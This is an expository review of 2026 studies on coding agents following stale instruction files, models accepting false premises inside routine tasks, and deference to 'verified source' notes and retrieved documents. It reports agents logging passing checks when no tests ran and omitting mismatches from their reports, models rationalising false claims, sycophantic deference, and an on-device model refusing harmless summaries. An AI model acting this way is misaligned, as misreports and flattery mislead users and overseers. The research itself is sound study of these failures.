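An agent can often discover that a command or file location in an instruction file is wrong by trying it. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three lines from such files that were correct when developers wrote them but became false when the code changed. They put small bugs into the projects and asked Claude Code, running Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, to fix them. The agents did each of the 22 tasks several times with the stale line, with a corrected line and with no line, for a total of 732 runs.

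| Stale line | Project | Runs that used the old path |
|---|---|---|
| A command for running the tests | pyflow | 78 of 80 |
| Steps for adding a component | aghub | 55 of 80 |
| The location of a piece of code | cog | 0 of 84 |

The agents used the old path when their task required it. In pyflow, they ran the tests after every fix, so they needed the test command. In cog, the stale line mentioned a file near the bugs, but no task required that file, and the agents ignored the line. An outdated instruction file therefore doesn't mislead agents just by being in the context.

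The pyflow line told agents to run `pytest tests/ifds`, which uses a standard Python tool to run the tests in that folder. Developers had moved the tests in July 2026. The agents usually shortened the tool's output with a second command:

```
pytest tests/ifds | tail
```

The first command failed because the folder no longer existed. But when commands are chained like this, the computer normally reports only whether the last one succeeded. `tail` had successfully displayed the end of an error message, so Claude Code recorded a success. In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with the stale line, the agent's first check of its repair ran no tests, although the printed text showed that none had run. Haiku often used a setting that also hid the error message.

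In 130 of the 133 runs that used an old path, the agent went on to find the current one, typically within two more calls. Agents fixed the bug in almost every run with either version of the line, so a test of the final code would have shown no difference. In pyflow, Sonnet made about 7.8 tool calls per run with the stale line and 5.8 with the corrected one. Mehtiyev and colleagues treat that difference as exploratory, and they detected no reliable increase for Haiku or in the other projects.

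This quick recovery adds to the comparison with Xu and Wu. In both experiments, the line in CLAUDE.md had the same rank and Claude Code delivered it in the same way. Yet agents dropped the old path almost as soon as it failed, while they kept to the old convention even after noticing that the code contradicted it. The difference may be that a missing folder stops the agent from following the line, whereas `print` still works in a project that uses logging, so the agent gets no error that would prompt it to reconsider.

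In half of the aghub tasks, the bug report named the faulty function and its current module, but Sonnet still searched the old folder in 12 of 20 such runs. The bug report and the instruction file both reached the model in user messages, so the priority of instructions over tool output can't explain why the file's outdated location influenced the search.

### Why the stale line stays in the file

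The agents mentioned the mismatch in their final reply in only 21 of the 133 runs that used an old path. In pyflow, whether Sonnet reported the missing folder depended on when it found it. When the bug report named the function, Sonnet usually ran the command to check its fix, and it mentioned the missing folder in 17 of 20 runs. In the 20 runs with a vaguer report, it found the problem earlier, while reproducing the bug, and never mentioned the folder. By the time it wrote the reply, it apparently no longer treated the failed command as relevant.

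In all 732 runs, no agent corrected the instruction file or suggested in its report that the stale line be corrected. The task was to fix a bug, so leaving the file alone was a reasonable reading of the request, and better than Codex CLI's unrequested rewrites. Haiku sometimes pointed out other outdated parts of the file and explained that it had left them because they were unrelated to the bug. But the agents could have proposed a one-line correction without making it themselves, which would have spared the next session the same detour.

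Correcting the line worked better than deleting it. No agent used an old path after the line was corrected, but agents still tried the old folder in 20 of 80 aghub runs when it was deleted, because the project's structure made that folder a natural guess. In pyflow, Sonnet needed as many calls without a test command as with the stale one, since it had to work out how to run the tests. Mohammadi and colleagues found the same order for conventions, where a correct standard worked best and a wrong one worked worst.

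Coding agents do not seem to routinely compare documentation with code in ordinary use. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) analysed 557 real sessions in which agents searched, read or edited documentation 3,033 times. They found no case in which an agent explicitly checked code against documentation. Agents were also less likely to run tests soon after consulting documentation than at other points in a session, even after the researchers controlled for the stage of the work.

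The absence of such checks is weaker evidence than it seems. The logs record which files an agent opened, but not docstrings as separate documents or instruction files that the software loaded automatically. An agent could also compare the two without leaving a recognisable trace. Claude Code did compare them in Xu and Wu's projects, where it listed the differences in its replies.

Coding agents often edit documentation, so a general reluctance to do so doesn't explain why they leave outdated lines uncorrected. Gao and Chen examined 33,097 sets of changes that coding agents had submitted to public projects and found that 41.5% changed documentation. When a submission had several steps and changed both code and documentation, agents edited the code first 4.7 times as often as they edited the documentation first. Agents update documentation when they treat it as part of the task, but in Mehtiyev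 and colleagues' tasks the job was to fix a bug in the code, which didn't include correcting the line that had misled them.

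## False statements inside routine requests

A coding agent can check a stale instruction against the project's files, but when a request contains a false premise about the outside world, the model may have only its training knowledge to check it against. Chen and colleagues tested whether models use that knowledge to correct the user, and whether they still do so when the request looks routine.

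Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 300 false premises on subjects from politics to agriculture, and the researchers reviewed each one. Eight models then received every premise in two forms. One was a bare request containing the false claim. The other put the same sentence inside a task, with details about the user, the format of the answer, and an instruction not to add anything extra.

One request asked for the main features of Tesla's Model S "when it first launched in 2008", but the car launched in 2012. Given only that sentence, DeepSeek-V3.2 pointed out the error and added that Tesla had unveiled a prototype in 2009 and that its 2008 car was the Roadster. In a longer version of the request, the user was writing a literature review, wanted formal prose in LaTeX (a document format common in science), and ended with "Limit your response to exactly what I've outlined." Given this version, DeepSeek described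 the "public debut of the Tesla Model S prototype in 2008".

In the second answer, the model turned the launch the user mentioned into the debut of a prototype. That makes 2008 sound more plausible, but it contradicts the 2009 date the model gave in its other answer. This looks like a small rationalisation, although one example can't show why the model chose those words.

### How often models stopped correcting

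GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the false premises in bare requests and 10.0% in tasks. Qwen3.5-Plus had the smallest drop, correcting 98.7% in bare requests and losing 19.3% of those corrections in tasks. Four of the eight models lost more than 80% of their corrections.

The researchers tried each false premise once in a bare request and then in up to ten task versions. They counted a correction as suppressed if the model fully accepted the premise in *any* of the task versions. So the 10.0% is the share of premises that GPT-5.1 corrected in the bare request and never fully accepted in a task. These figures don't mean that GPT-5.1 accepts nine in ten false premises whenever someone puts them in a task.

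The appendix also gives results for a single task version:

| Model | Accepted in the bare request | Accepted in one task version | Accepted in at least one of up to ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.7% | 30.0% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.3% | 60.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.3% | 58.3% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 5.0% | 50.0% | 81.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 31.0% |

The last column counts only premises that the model corrected in the bare request. Repeated attempts can account for much of the difference between the last two columns. If a model accepts a premise 4% of the time and each attempt is independent, its chance of accepting it at least once in ten attempts is 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about 34%, which is close to Sonnet's 31%. The same calculation for GPT-5.1 gives 97%, somewhat above the observed 90%, presumably because the model is much less likely to accept some premises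 than others.

The single-version column better reflects what a user would experience. It still shows a large effect for most of these models, but the ranking changes. GPT-5.1 looks worst over ten attempts, but in a single task it accepted false premises about half as often as DeepSeek or Gemini.

The scoring was lenient in that an answer counted as full acceptance only if it treated the claim as fact without hedging. If a model wrote 2012 instead of 2008 without comment, the researchers counted that as a weak correction, although the user wouldn't be told that the request contained an error. A language model did the scoring, and on 200 sampled answers it agreed with human annotators 93.5% of the time about whether the answer had corrected the premise.

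### The instruction not to comment

Every full task version discouraged the model from saying more than the user asked for, so the experiment partly measures whether models follow that instruction. Chen and colleagues tested each part of the task wording separately on six models. Saying who the user was, as in "I'm a grad student", raised full acceptance by an average of only 0.4 percentage points. A mild instruction to stay within the request raised it by 10.1 points, and a length limit raised it by 8.9. All the parts together raised it by 32.6 points.

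The results mostly don't support the idea that length limits matter because they leave no room for a correction. Gemini accepted 29.3% of the premises with a 50-word limit and 39.5% with a 3,000-word limit. Its rate fell to 14.7% only when the researchers removed the limit. However, GPT-5.1 accepted fewer premises as the limit increased, so lack of room may play some part for that model.

The researchers then varied how firmly the user discouraged comment, keeping a 50-word limit throughout:

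| Example of the wording | Gemini | GPT-5.1 | Grok | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No such instruction | 17.3% | 10.3% | 13.3% | 26.3% |
| "without any extra explanations" | 29.0% | 18.3% | 28.3% | 34.0% |
| "no need to verify the basics" | 84.0% | 61.0% | 36.3% | 38.3% |
| "publication-ready", to go directly into a paper | 89.7% | 87.3% | 89.3% | 62.7% |
| "don't add caveats or disclaimers" | 97.3% | 90.0% | 71.7% | 55.0% |
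| "Do not question the premise" | 75.3% | 38.0% | 20.3% | 30.7% |

GPT-5.1's rate of full acceptance for the same 300 premises ranged from about 10% to 90%, depending on the prompt. The example prompts also differ in other details, such as whether the user claims to be a professor, so the instruction may not explain the whole range. The last prompt also told the model to ignore its safety guidelines, and the researchers suspect that this triggered trained refusals, which would explain why acceptance fell.

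A model told "don't add caveats or disclaimers" is following instructions when it doesn't point out a false date, but it doesn't have to repeat the date. DeepSeek could have dated the launch to 2012 without mentioning the change, and the scoring would have allowed it. A silent correction isn't possible when the user asks about an event that never happened, because the only accurate answer is to say so.

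Accepting a false statement is harder to excuse when the prompt uses one of the milder phrases. Someone who plans to paste the answer straight into a paper presumably wants it to be true and is unlikely to check it again. That wording raised GPT-5.1's acceptance rate to 87.3%, almost as high as the rate under the explicit ban on caveats.

### What the researchers measured inside Qwen3.5-9B

Chen and colleagues call this behaviour "knowing but not correcting". They took 134 premises that Qwen3.5-9B had corrected in the bare request but accepted in a task, and compared the model's internal state in the two cases to test whether it still represented the error internally during the task.

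The first comparison was between the vectors for the words of the false claim itself when the model went on to correct it and when it did not. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in exactly the same direction, was above 0.99 at every layer, so the model encoded the claim in nearly the same way in both cases.

The model's surprisal on the claim's words also matched, with the correlation of 0.96 mentioned earlier. The correlation for entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its predictions over possible next words, was 0.90.

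The two cases differed at the final position of the input, from which the model starts its answer. In the early layers, attention from this position to the claim was about 0.6 times as high in the task as in the bare request. In the later layers, it was 2 to 2.3 times as high.

The vector at that final position diverged too. The researchers reduced these vectors to two dimensions and plotted them. The bare requests and the tasks overlapped at layers 3 to 7, were clearly apart at layers 11 to 23, and moved slightly closer again towards the end of the model's 32 layers.

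The paper links these measurements in a causal chain. The model detects the error, but the rest of the task draws early attention away from it. By the middle layers the model is already set to comply, and attention returns to the claim too late to change that.

All four measurements are correlational, and the first two are weaker evidence than they appear. In a model of this kind, later text cannot affect the vector for an earlier word. In the Tesla example, only the sentence about the user's literature review comes before the claim. The requests for LaTeX and for nothing extra come after it, so they could not have changed how the model encoded the claim or how surprising it was. The sentence about the user could have, but such sentences had almost no effect on whether models corrected the claim. Near-identical encoding is therefore expected, regardless of how the later instructions affected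 the model's use of the error.

The divergence at the final position has a different problem, because the model corrected the claim only in response to bare requests and complied only with longer prompts that included formatting instructions. The vectors may have separated because the model was about to comply, or only because one set of prompts asked for LaTeX. Comparing tasks that led to compliance against tasks that led to correction would help separate these explanations. The same applies to attention, which the researchers measured but didn't manipulate.

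The word "knowing" also fits some premises better than others. Qwen3.5-9B fully accepted 28.2% of the premises that credited an achievement to the wrong person or work, but 68.4% of those about product versions that don't exist. A model can learn in training that the Model S launched in 2012, but it can't rule out that a product with a certain name was released after its training ended. Accepting a premise about such a product may therefore reflect reasonable uncertainty about recent events.

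### Steering the model towards correction

The causal evidence comes from steering. Chen and colleagues calculated their activation direction from 30 further pairs of requests and added it at layer 11 for every token the model wrote. Qwen3.5-9B then corrected 78 of the 134 premises (58.2%). It had corrected none before steering because the researchers had chosen premises that it failed to correct.

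In a trial with 20 requests, steering with the calculated direction corrected 50% of the responses, while a random direction of the same strength corrected 10%. So some of the improvement would come from almost any disturbance, but most depends on the particular direction. On the same requests, steering corrected 15% at layer 3, 50% at layer 11 and 5% at layer 31, which is consistent with the idea that the middle layers determine the response.

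The experiment shows that the model's state at layer 11 influences whether it corrects a claim, but not that the direction represents suppressed knowledge. The researchers computed the direction by subtracting the model's states on tasks from its states on bare requests, so adding it may push the model to respond as if it had received a bare request. That would restore many corrections without a separate "correct the user" signal.

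The 58.2% includes partial corrections, in which the model expressed doubt but still wrote from the false premise. Steering also lowered accuracy on 233 questions from MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, from 77.6% to 61.0%. All 134 test requests contained a false premise, so it is unknown how often the steered model would wrongly "correct" a true one. This is a concern because models asked to look for inconsistencies in documentation flagged far too much.

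On Llama 3.1 8B, steering raised correction from 39.6% to 53.7%, about as much as existing methods did. (That model started above zero because the researchers had picked the premises for Qwen's failures.)

A second method locates the false claim by the jump in attention between early and late layers, then strengthens that part of the input in the last full-attention layer. With this method, Qwen3.5-9B corrected 32.8% of the false premises without a drop in its MMLU-Pro score. It corrected 43.0% of wrong details about real things but only 14.5% of wholly invented events, perhaps because an invented event doesn't contradict any particular fact the model learned in training.

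The Tesla request was one of the cases where steering failed and this second method succeeded. The new answer began by noting that the Model S did not launch in 2008. It then gave 2012 as the year Tesla first unveiled the car, which contradicts DeepSeek's earlier mention of a 2009 prototype.

### Requests that leave room for a correction

*Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) avoids the main ambiguity in Chen and colleagues' tasks, because nothing in its requests discourages the model from commenting on errors. The researchers turned wrong answers to multiple-choice exam questions into false statements. In some requests, a student preparing for an exam asks for search terms or study resources related to the statement, and in others a professor asks for academic papers. For example, a student might ask for resources on why sunspots increase every hundred years, when the real cycle lasts about eleven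 years.

Seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. They pushed back in 65.3% of their replies to these requests. Most models pushed back less often than when the user asked directly whether the statement was true. The source the user gave for the statement also affected how often they pushed back. Two Qwen 3.5 models pushed back about as often when asked for resources as when asked directly. Qwen3.5-Plus had also lost the fewest corrections in the earlier experiment, but the smaller Qwen3.5-9B had lost almost half.

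So models often correct a false premise when the wording allows it, but about a third of these replies contained no pushback. Studies of medical questions report worse results. *Cancer-Myth* tested models on 585 questions about cancer with false premises that experts had verified, and no model, including GPT-5, corrected them more than 43% of the time. The questions were designed to make models fail, so models could do better on questions from ordinary patients. *MedRedFlag* used more than 1,100 real health questions from Reddit that needed redirecting instead of a direct answer. Models often answered them directly, even when they had detected the faulty premise.

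A request can also be illogical without the user sounding unsure or asking for agreement. *When Helpfulness Backfires* found that models went along with flawed requests about drugs even when they knew enough to identify the flaw. According to the paper, tests of medical knowledge therefore don't show whether a model will use that knowledge to object to a flawed request.

### Corrections that readers miss

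*Pushback in a Haystack* labels individual phrases in a reply to show how clearly a model corrects the user, whereas most studies label the whole reply as either correcting the user or not. Two of its four labels cover corrections. An explicit refutation calls the statement false, while indirect pushback is softer, for instance saying that the idea "is increasingly viewed as an oversimplification". The other two labels cover praise for the statement and confirmation that it is right.

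Models mixed pushback with praise or confirmation in 29.4% of replies to the requests for information, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 60.1% of its replies. The affirmation usually came first. Typically, fewer than half of the replies that pushed back included an explicit refutation, and indirect pushback was especially common in Hindi, Chinese and Yoruba.

The replies also averaged 46.7 lines, only two or three of which contained pushback. A student who had asked for search terms could easily copy them and miss the correction.

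To find out what people concluded from such replies, the researchers recruited 300 online workers who spoke English, German or Chinese. Each person saw five replies of one type: explicit refutation, indirect pushback, affirmation followed by indirect pushback, or affirmation alone. The researchers presented the study as an evaluation of the models' suggestions and had people list three search terms they would use. People rated the false statement's accuracy on a five-point scale before and after reading each reply.

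Among English and German speakers, only explicit refutations reliably lowered accuracy ratings of false statements. After indirect pushback, English speakers rated the false statement inaccurate 28.7% of the time, and German speakers 28.6%. When the model explicitly called the statement false, these figures rose to 46.7% and 43.8%, but both groups still rated it neutral or accurate more than half the time.

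Among Chinese speakers, by contrast, only affirmation followed by indirect pushback significantly lowered ratings. The researchers had expected that reply to work worse than either kind of pushback without affirmation. The result could reflect a real difference in how people read indirect language. But dividing 300 people among three languages and four types of reply leaves an average of 25 per group, and the Chinese speakers also reported more education, so the result needs to be replicated before anyone builds on it.

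The participants were not studying for a real exam, and students who were might read more closely or skim even more. Still, the result shows that a user can come away believing a false statement even when the model detects the mismatch and mentions it, which a count of flagged errors would not reveal. Developers might likewise miss the conflicts that the coding agents listed at the end of their replies, since Xu and Wu counted whether an agent mentioned the conflict, not whether a developer would notice it.

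### Confident answers from a model on the device

Users have even fewer signs of an error when a model answers with high confidence and doesn't correct a false premise in the request. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audited the small language model that Apple lets outside developers build into their apps. The model runs on the user's device, often with no other system checking its output.

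They gave it 110 questions with a false premise, such as a question about a property of something that doesn't exist. It answered 69.1% of them while rating its own confidence at 80 or more out of 100. On the same questions, three models of similar size did far better:

| Model | Confident answers to false premises |
|---|---|
| Apple's on-device model | 69.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 26.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12.7% |
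| Ministral 3B | 7.3% |

Small size alone therefore can't explain the result. Apple's model also wasn't generally reluctant to decline. It was too cautious in another task, where it refused to summarise 18.4% of a set of harmless texts, including emails and news. The other three models refused none of them.

Part of the gap may come from how the models report confidence. Apple's model reported an average confidence of 98.8 on ordinary factual questions, and its confidence was no higher when it was right than when it was wrong. A competitor that accepted the same premise but reported a confidence of 70 would not have counted in the table. Apple's model also had to answer in a fixed structure on a laptop, while the others ran on a remote service. Pandey and colleagues didn't record which version of Apple's model they tested, so a later update may behave differently.

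They also tested whether a user could spot a wrong answer from its appearance. A program trained on 15 visible features of 3,019 confident answers, such as length, hedging and stated confidence, separated right answers from wrong ones with a score of 0.55, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A person who doesn't already know the answer would therefore find almost nothing in the text to show that it's wrong. Only 108 of the 2,161 wrong answers involved false premises, so this result mostly describes ordinary factual errors.

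Pandey and colleagues got much better results by sampling five answers to each question and withholding the reply when the answers disagreed. On 76 questions with false premises, confident wrong answers fell from 75.0% to 2.6%. But the model also answered only 28.2% of factual questions. Of those answers, 82.8% were right, compared with 42.7% before.

The method probably works because a model that invents a detail tends to invent a different one each time. It should help less when the false detail is already in the request, since the model can repeat "2008" in all five answers. *Answer Disagreement Detects Unreliable Large Language Model Responses in Medical Question Answering* (Eryılmaz, Bahn and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models, recommends using disagreement to pick out answers for review, but similarly warns against ever treating agreement as proof that an answer is correct.

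### Telling the model to double-check

Telling a model to check first takes much less computation than generating five answers, but it can make results worse, according to Yesil Science's *MISP-Bench* (2026), a summary of a preprint by Jeong, Kim, Park and Lee. The researchers gave ten small and mid-sized models 1,430 medical questions and 294 mathematics problems in which the user had already suggested a wrong answer, faulty reasoning, or both. When they added an instruction to verify the reasoning first, some models recovered, some didn't change, and four did worse.

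Yesil Science suggests this happens because a model that reasons too poorly to find the error uses the extra working to justify it. That would resemble QwQ-32B's search for numbers that add up to 12. But counting the models that got worse doesn't test this explanation, and an instruction to verify the *reasoning* may instead draw more attention to the user's faulty argument.

The models went along with 78% of the wrong answers that matched a common mistake and 39% of the less plausible ones. Models that believed whatever the user supplied would accept both kinds equally often.

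Chen and colleagues also tried instructing models to identify and flag factual errors before starting the task. With this instruction, Qwen3.5-9B corrected 20.5% of the 134 premises, up from none, while Llama 3.1 8B stayed at about 38%. Xu and Wu's one-sentence instruction had a much larger effect on coding agents, but it specified which source to follow, and the agents could open the files containing the evidence. With a general instruction to check the facts, the model has to find the error using only what it learned in training.

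A smaller prompt seems to help more. The Qwen 3.5 models pushed back most in *Pushback in a Haystack*, and their written reasoning contained "wait" more than 95% of the time, compared with 2.7% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers therefore started models' replies with "Wait a minute" and let them continue. Pushback rose, and for some models in English it reached the level they showed when asked directly whether the statement was true. The replies also contained less praise and fewer indirect corrections, though these didn't disappear. However, some of the added pushback was against true statements.

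## Wrong answers attributed to a trusted source

False claims can also reach a model in a document. In retrieval-augmented generation, software searches a collection of documents for passages relevant to a question and adds them to the model's input. This lets a model answer questions about things it never learned, but a retrieved passage may contradict something it learned correctly. In May 2024, a search engine displayed advice to add glue to pizza sauce. *Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) traces the advice to a forum joke that the model repeated faithfully.

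### ClashEval

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, sports records, news and other facts. Each model answered every question with and without a document, and the answer without one showed how the model responded from its training alone.

The researchers then altered the answer inside the document. They multiplied many of the numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10. They changed names to three different degrees, so Bob Green might become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

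| Model | Kept its own right answer over a wrong document | Adopted the wrong document's answer | Adopted a right document's answer after being wrong alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 59% | 31% | 90% |
| Claude Sonnet | 44% | 40% | 88% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 39% | 49% | 86% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 61% | 90% |
| GPT-3.5 | 24% | 63% | 84% |
| Llama 3 | 21% | 53% | 79% |

The models adopted a wrong answer less often when it was far from the truth or when they were confident in their own answer. The researchers measured confidence by the probability the model gave to the words of that answer. Depending on the subject, a 10-point rise in that probability lowered adoption by 1 to 4.5 points. So even these older models' answers depended on what they had learned in training as well as on the document. However, they were more likely to adopt a slightly wrong drug dose than an absurd one.

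Wu and colleagues also tried choosing between the model's answers with and without the document by comparing its confidence in each. For GPT-4o, this cut errors from trusting wrong documents by about two thirds but quadrupled errors from ignoring correct ones.

### A note from a "verified source"

In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) gave eight models trivia questions with two options and no supporting document. In one version, a note read "According to the verified source, the answer is", followed by the wrong option. When asked which planet the moon Ophelia belongs to, Qwen3.5-27B correctly answered Uranus without the note but answered Saturn when the note named Saturn.

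| Model | Wrong answers without a note | Right answers that flipped with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 9.4% | 87.5% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 53.2% | 82.9% |
| OLMo-2-32B | 18.2% | 82.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 22.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 10.0% | 62.9% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 25.1% | 44.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.9% | 44.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.1% | 0.6% |

In seven of the eight models, the note flipped between 45% and 88% of the answers that had been right. OLMo-3.1's flips are less worrying because, without the note, it did no better than guessing between the two options. Many of its right answers may have been lucky guesses, which it is reasonable to drop when a source disagrees. Guessing can't explain much of the result for Grok or Gemma, which got about nine in ten questions right without the note.

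Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely deferred to the note. The researchers regard this as a real difference, because the same prompt affected every other model. Their program could interpret only about 77% of Gemini's answers, against more than 91% for each of the others, but the difference in how often the models deferred is too large for that to be a likely explanation. A capable model therefore does not inevitably defer to such a note.

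The prompt asked for one short sentence, which left little room to mention a conflict, so the experiment measures only source choice.

To test whether any note would have the same effect, Kumar and Chopra kept the question and the wrong answer fixed and changed only the note's wording. A hedged note ("One source suggests...") flipped the fewest answers in all five models they tested this way, and one citing a "verified source" flipped the most. Gemma answered wrongly about 13% of the time with hedged wording, 21% with a firmer suggestion and 66% or more when the note mentioned a verified source. So the authority claimed for a wrong answer has a much larger effect than its mere presence in the prompt.

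This is partly sensible, since a verified claim is better evidence than a rumour. But the prompt gave no evidence that the claim had been verified, and anyone can type the word "verified". Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, found a similar gradient when the supposed authorities were people. Across 11 models and questions in mathematics, law and medicine, wrong endorsements lowered accuracy more when the endorser's stated expertise was higher. The models also became more confident in their wrong answers.

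### The same wrong answer from a user

Deferring to a wrong claim looks like sycophancy, so Kumar and Chopra compared the note with a user's statement endorsing the same wrong answer, such as "I'm a domain expert and I'm pretty sure the answer is" Saturn.

Grok's share of wrong answers rose by 79.6 percentage points with the source note and by 0.8 with the user's claim. GPT-5.4's rose by 34.5 points with the note and fell by 3.1 with the user's claim. The note also had a far larger effect than the user's claim on GPT-OSS and Gemma. The difference was smaller in Qwen3.5 and OLMo-3.1, where the user's claim had 85% and 75% of the note's effect, respectively. OLMo-2 responded about equally to both.

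The two prompts differ in wording as well as speaker, since "pretty sure" is weaker than "verified". In a later test, the researchers attributed an identically worded claim either to the user or to a verified expert source. The gap between source and user shrank from 86.5 to 50.0 points in GPT-OSS and from 34.8 to 20.1 in Qwen3.5, so the wording accounted for a good part of the difference. Some of the remaining gap may reflect stated expertise, because the later test no longer described the user as an expert.

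### Removing a direction to test a cause

A model could respond more strongly to sources than to users and still process both in the same way. To test for this, Kumar and Chopra calculated one activation direction for each kind of claim. The source direction is the model's average internal state when a source note names the wrong answer, minus its average state without a note. The user direction is the same difference for the user's claim.

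Chen and colleagues added a direction to make a model correct false premises. Here the researchers took one away. If *h* is the model's state and *v* is the direction, scaled to length one, the new state is

*h′* = *h* − (*h* · *v*) *v*

The product *h* · *v* measures how much of the state *h* lies along the direction *v*. Removing that component leaves the rest of the state unchanged. For example, if *h* is (3, 4) and *v* is (1, 0), the product is 3, and removing the component leaves (0, 4).

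If removing a direction makes the model stop following the note, its answer must have depended on something along that direction. Removing random directions changed the results by only 1 or 2 points, so the effect doesn't come from disturbing the model in general.

The researchers removed each direction from both kinds of prompt. In Qwen3.5, the share of answers that followed the wrong claim changed as follows:

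| Direction removed | Wrong answer from a source | Wrong answer from a user |
|---|---|---|
| Source | −69.6 points | −16.8 points |
| User | −10.8 points | −41.6 points |
| Assistant persona | 0.0 points | −0.4 points |

Removing each direction mainly affected the claim that direction was built from. If deference to sources and agreement with users were the same thing inside the model, removing either direction should have reduced both by similar amounts. The last row is a control for the possibility that the model follows notes simply because it is acting as an obliging assistant. It uses a direction that separates the model's normal assistant role from other characters it can play.

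The result is surprising because the source and user directions are almost parallel. Their cosine similarity is 0.91 in Qwen3.5 and 0.995 in GPT-OSS, where the angle between them is about 6 degrees. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the two directions share a large part, which represents that someone has endorsed an answer, and differ in a small part that represents who endorsed it. This is their interpretation, since they did not isolate the shared part.

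To test the difference more directly, they subtracted the model's average state for user claims from its average state for source claims, removed what the two averages had in common, and used the remainder to shift the model's state from "source" towards "user". The prompt stayed the same. In three models, this closed 55% to 61% of the gap in compliance between source and user claims, and shifting the state the other way made the models follow users more.

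If deference to sources depends on something other than what causes sycophancy, a model trained against sycophancy could learn to resist users and still accept whatever a document attributes to an authority. Grok's answers fit this pattern. However, Kumar and Chopra didn't compare a model before and after such training, which can change a model in more ways than removing one direction does. Their result therefore shows that training against sycophancy might not reduce deference to sources, but it doesn't rule out that it could.

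When the researchers moved the endorsement into text presented as a retrieved document, removing the source direction still lowered compliance by 22 to 31 points in four models, while removing the user direction lowered it by less than 5. But Qwen3.5 followed the claim only about half as often in a document as in a note beside the question. It followed the claim even less often in a system message, although developers train models to prioritize system messages over tool output.

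### Where the separation fails

The separation is clear in Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS but only partial in OLMo-3.1. Removing OLMo-3.1's user direction left its deference to sources unchanged, as expected. But removing its source direction lowered agreement with users by 37.2 points, slightly more than the 33.8-point drop from removing its user direction.

In OLMo-2, removing the assistant direction reduced deference to sources by 70.1 points, about as much as removing the source direction (65.9). Because the researchers couldn't distinguish the two effects, they left OLMo-2 out of their causal claim. Gemma deferred to most source notes, but removing the direction fitted for endorsements hardly changed its answers. That direction seems to represent an endorsement without controlling how the model responds to it. Nobody outside OpenAI, xAI and Google could run these tests on GPT-5.4, Grok or Gemini,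 because the companies don't give access to the models' internal states.

Another experiment suggests that the two behaviours overlap. The researchers took the endorsement direction from the trivia notes and added it during conversations in which a user kept repeating a false claim. This raised the share of conversations in which GPT-OSS eventually gave in from 39% to 91%. Some of the increase may be due to general breakdown, since in one published example the model began repeating itself in loops.

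### When following the text is right

When trivia questions came with misleading notes, removing the endorsement direction cut Qwen3.5's wrong answers from 42.7% to 5.2%. But Kumar and Chopra did not test whether the model could still learn from a correct note, and they warn against making models ignore all outside information.

There are good reasons for a model to follow a document over its training. The document may be newer than the training data. It may be private, like a company's price list or a patient's records, so the model could not have learned its contents. Or the user may have invented the facts on purpose, as in a logic puzzle set in a world where the Sun rises in the west, and correcting them would get in the way.

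Newer text can help a model answer questions about events after its training data ended. *FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) asked six models 3,629 questions about events, roughly half of which took place after the models' training data ended. GPT-5.1 correctly answered 4.6% of the questions about these newer events without a passage and 86.9% with a true passage.

When given a false passage, GPT-5.1 adopted the false answer 92.0% of the time for newer events and 42.7% of the time for older ones. In both cases, the prompt warned that the passage might be incorrect and asked for the answer the model believed. GPT-5.1 was much better at resisting false passages when it had some knowledge to check them against. Without any, it could not tell a plausible false report from a true one, and rejecting both would have lost most of the benefit of retrieval.

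Pham Van and Tran put the choice in mathematical terms. Suppose a right answer scores +1, a wrong answer −1 and no answer 0, and let *π* be the share of documents that are right. A model that always follows the document has an average score of

*π* − (1 − *π*) = 2*π* − 1

Suppose a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses one. If the document is right with probability *π* and the model's own knowledge is right with probability *m*, always following the document scores 2*π* − 1 on average, and always relying on its own knowledge scores 2*m* − 1. Following the document is therefore better whenever *π* is greater than *m*. With documents that are right 95% of the time and a model that is right 70% of the time, the scores are 0.9 and 0.4.

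*Don't Pick a Winner* proves a more general version, in which any fixed rule's score is a linear function of *π*. A rule that is best where documents are reliable can therefore be bad where they aren't. For example, always following the document would score about −0.78 on the version of ClashEval that Pham Van and Tran used, because 89% of its records had an altered document, but it would work well in a carefully maintained library.

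Detecting a conflict between a document and the model's own answer doesn't show which is right. Pham Van and Tran measured how much a document changed Llama 3.1 8B's predictions for the first word of its answer. Wrong documents changed the predictions more than right ones did. But among the wrong documents, the average change was nearly the same whether the model's own answer was right (0.375) or wrong (0.367).

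AdaCAD, an existing method, pushes the model further towards the document the more the two disagree. When Llama was given a wrong document for a question it could answer alone, it answered wrongly 69.7% of the time with AdaCAD, compared with 19.9% with ordinary prompting. Pham Van and Tran instead have the user estimate how often the documents are right, and combine that estimate with the model's confidence in particular facts. On their own test, their method beat the best fixed method by up to 26 points. It did worse than ordinary reading on questions about housing law, where the model's own answers were mostly wrong.

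### What the task asks for

The user's request can also determine which source the model should use. In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2026) gave models the same conflicting facts in five kinds of task. In one, the model only had to copy a sentence from a passage. In another, it had to answer from the passage alone, even if the passage contradicted its own knowledge. In a third, it had to ignore the passage and answer from that knowledge. In the other two, it had to report both sides of a conflict.

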